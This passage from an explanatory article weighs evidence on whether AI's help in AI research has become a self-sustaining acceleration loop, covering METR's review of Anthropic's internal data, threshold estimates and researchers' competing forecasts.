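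The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate listed in the paper puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself. If research effort is more than tripling each year, the threshold rises. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In a note for METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

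Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of less than two. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. Its models succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Tasks of roughly 15 minutes were the longest they could do with 80 per cent reliability, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview managed three-hour tasks with the same reliability on METR's coding benchmark. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap suggests that benchmarks overstate how much research AI can do alone.

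The newest evidence points the other way. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the capabilities index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

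Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several warnings from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to employees' claims that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

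The report is good evidence that progress at one company has accelerated, but weaker evidence about why. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, since Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. Speed alone can't settle that question either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), small improvements can start to build on one another before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even when they don't.

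Researchers still disagree about what comes next. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), on the blog Noahpinion, summarises both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit of progress takes more work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. Several forecasters brought their predictions forward after the report, though thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some overreacted.

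Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach far beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in work that machines can check themselves, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lag. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.
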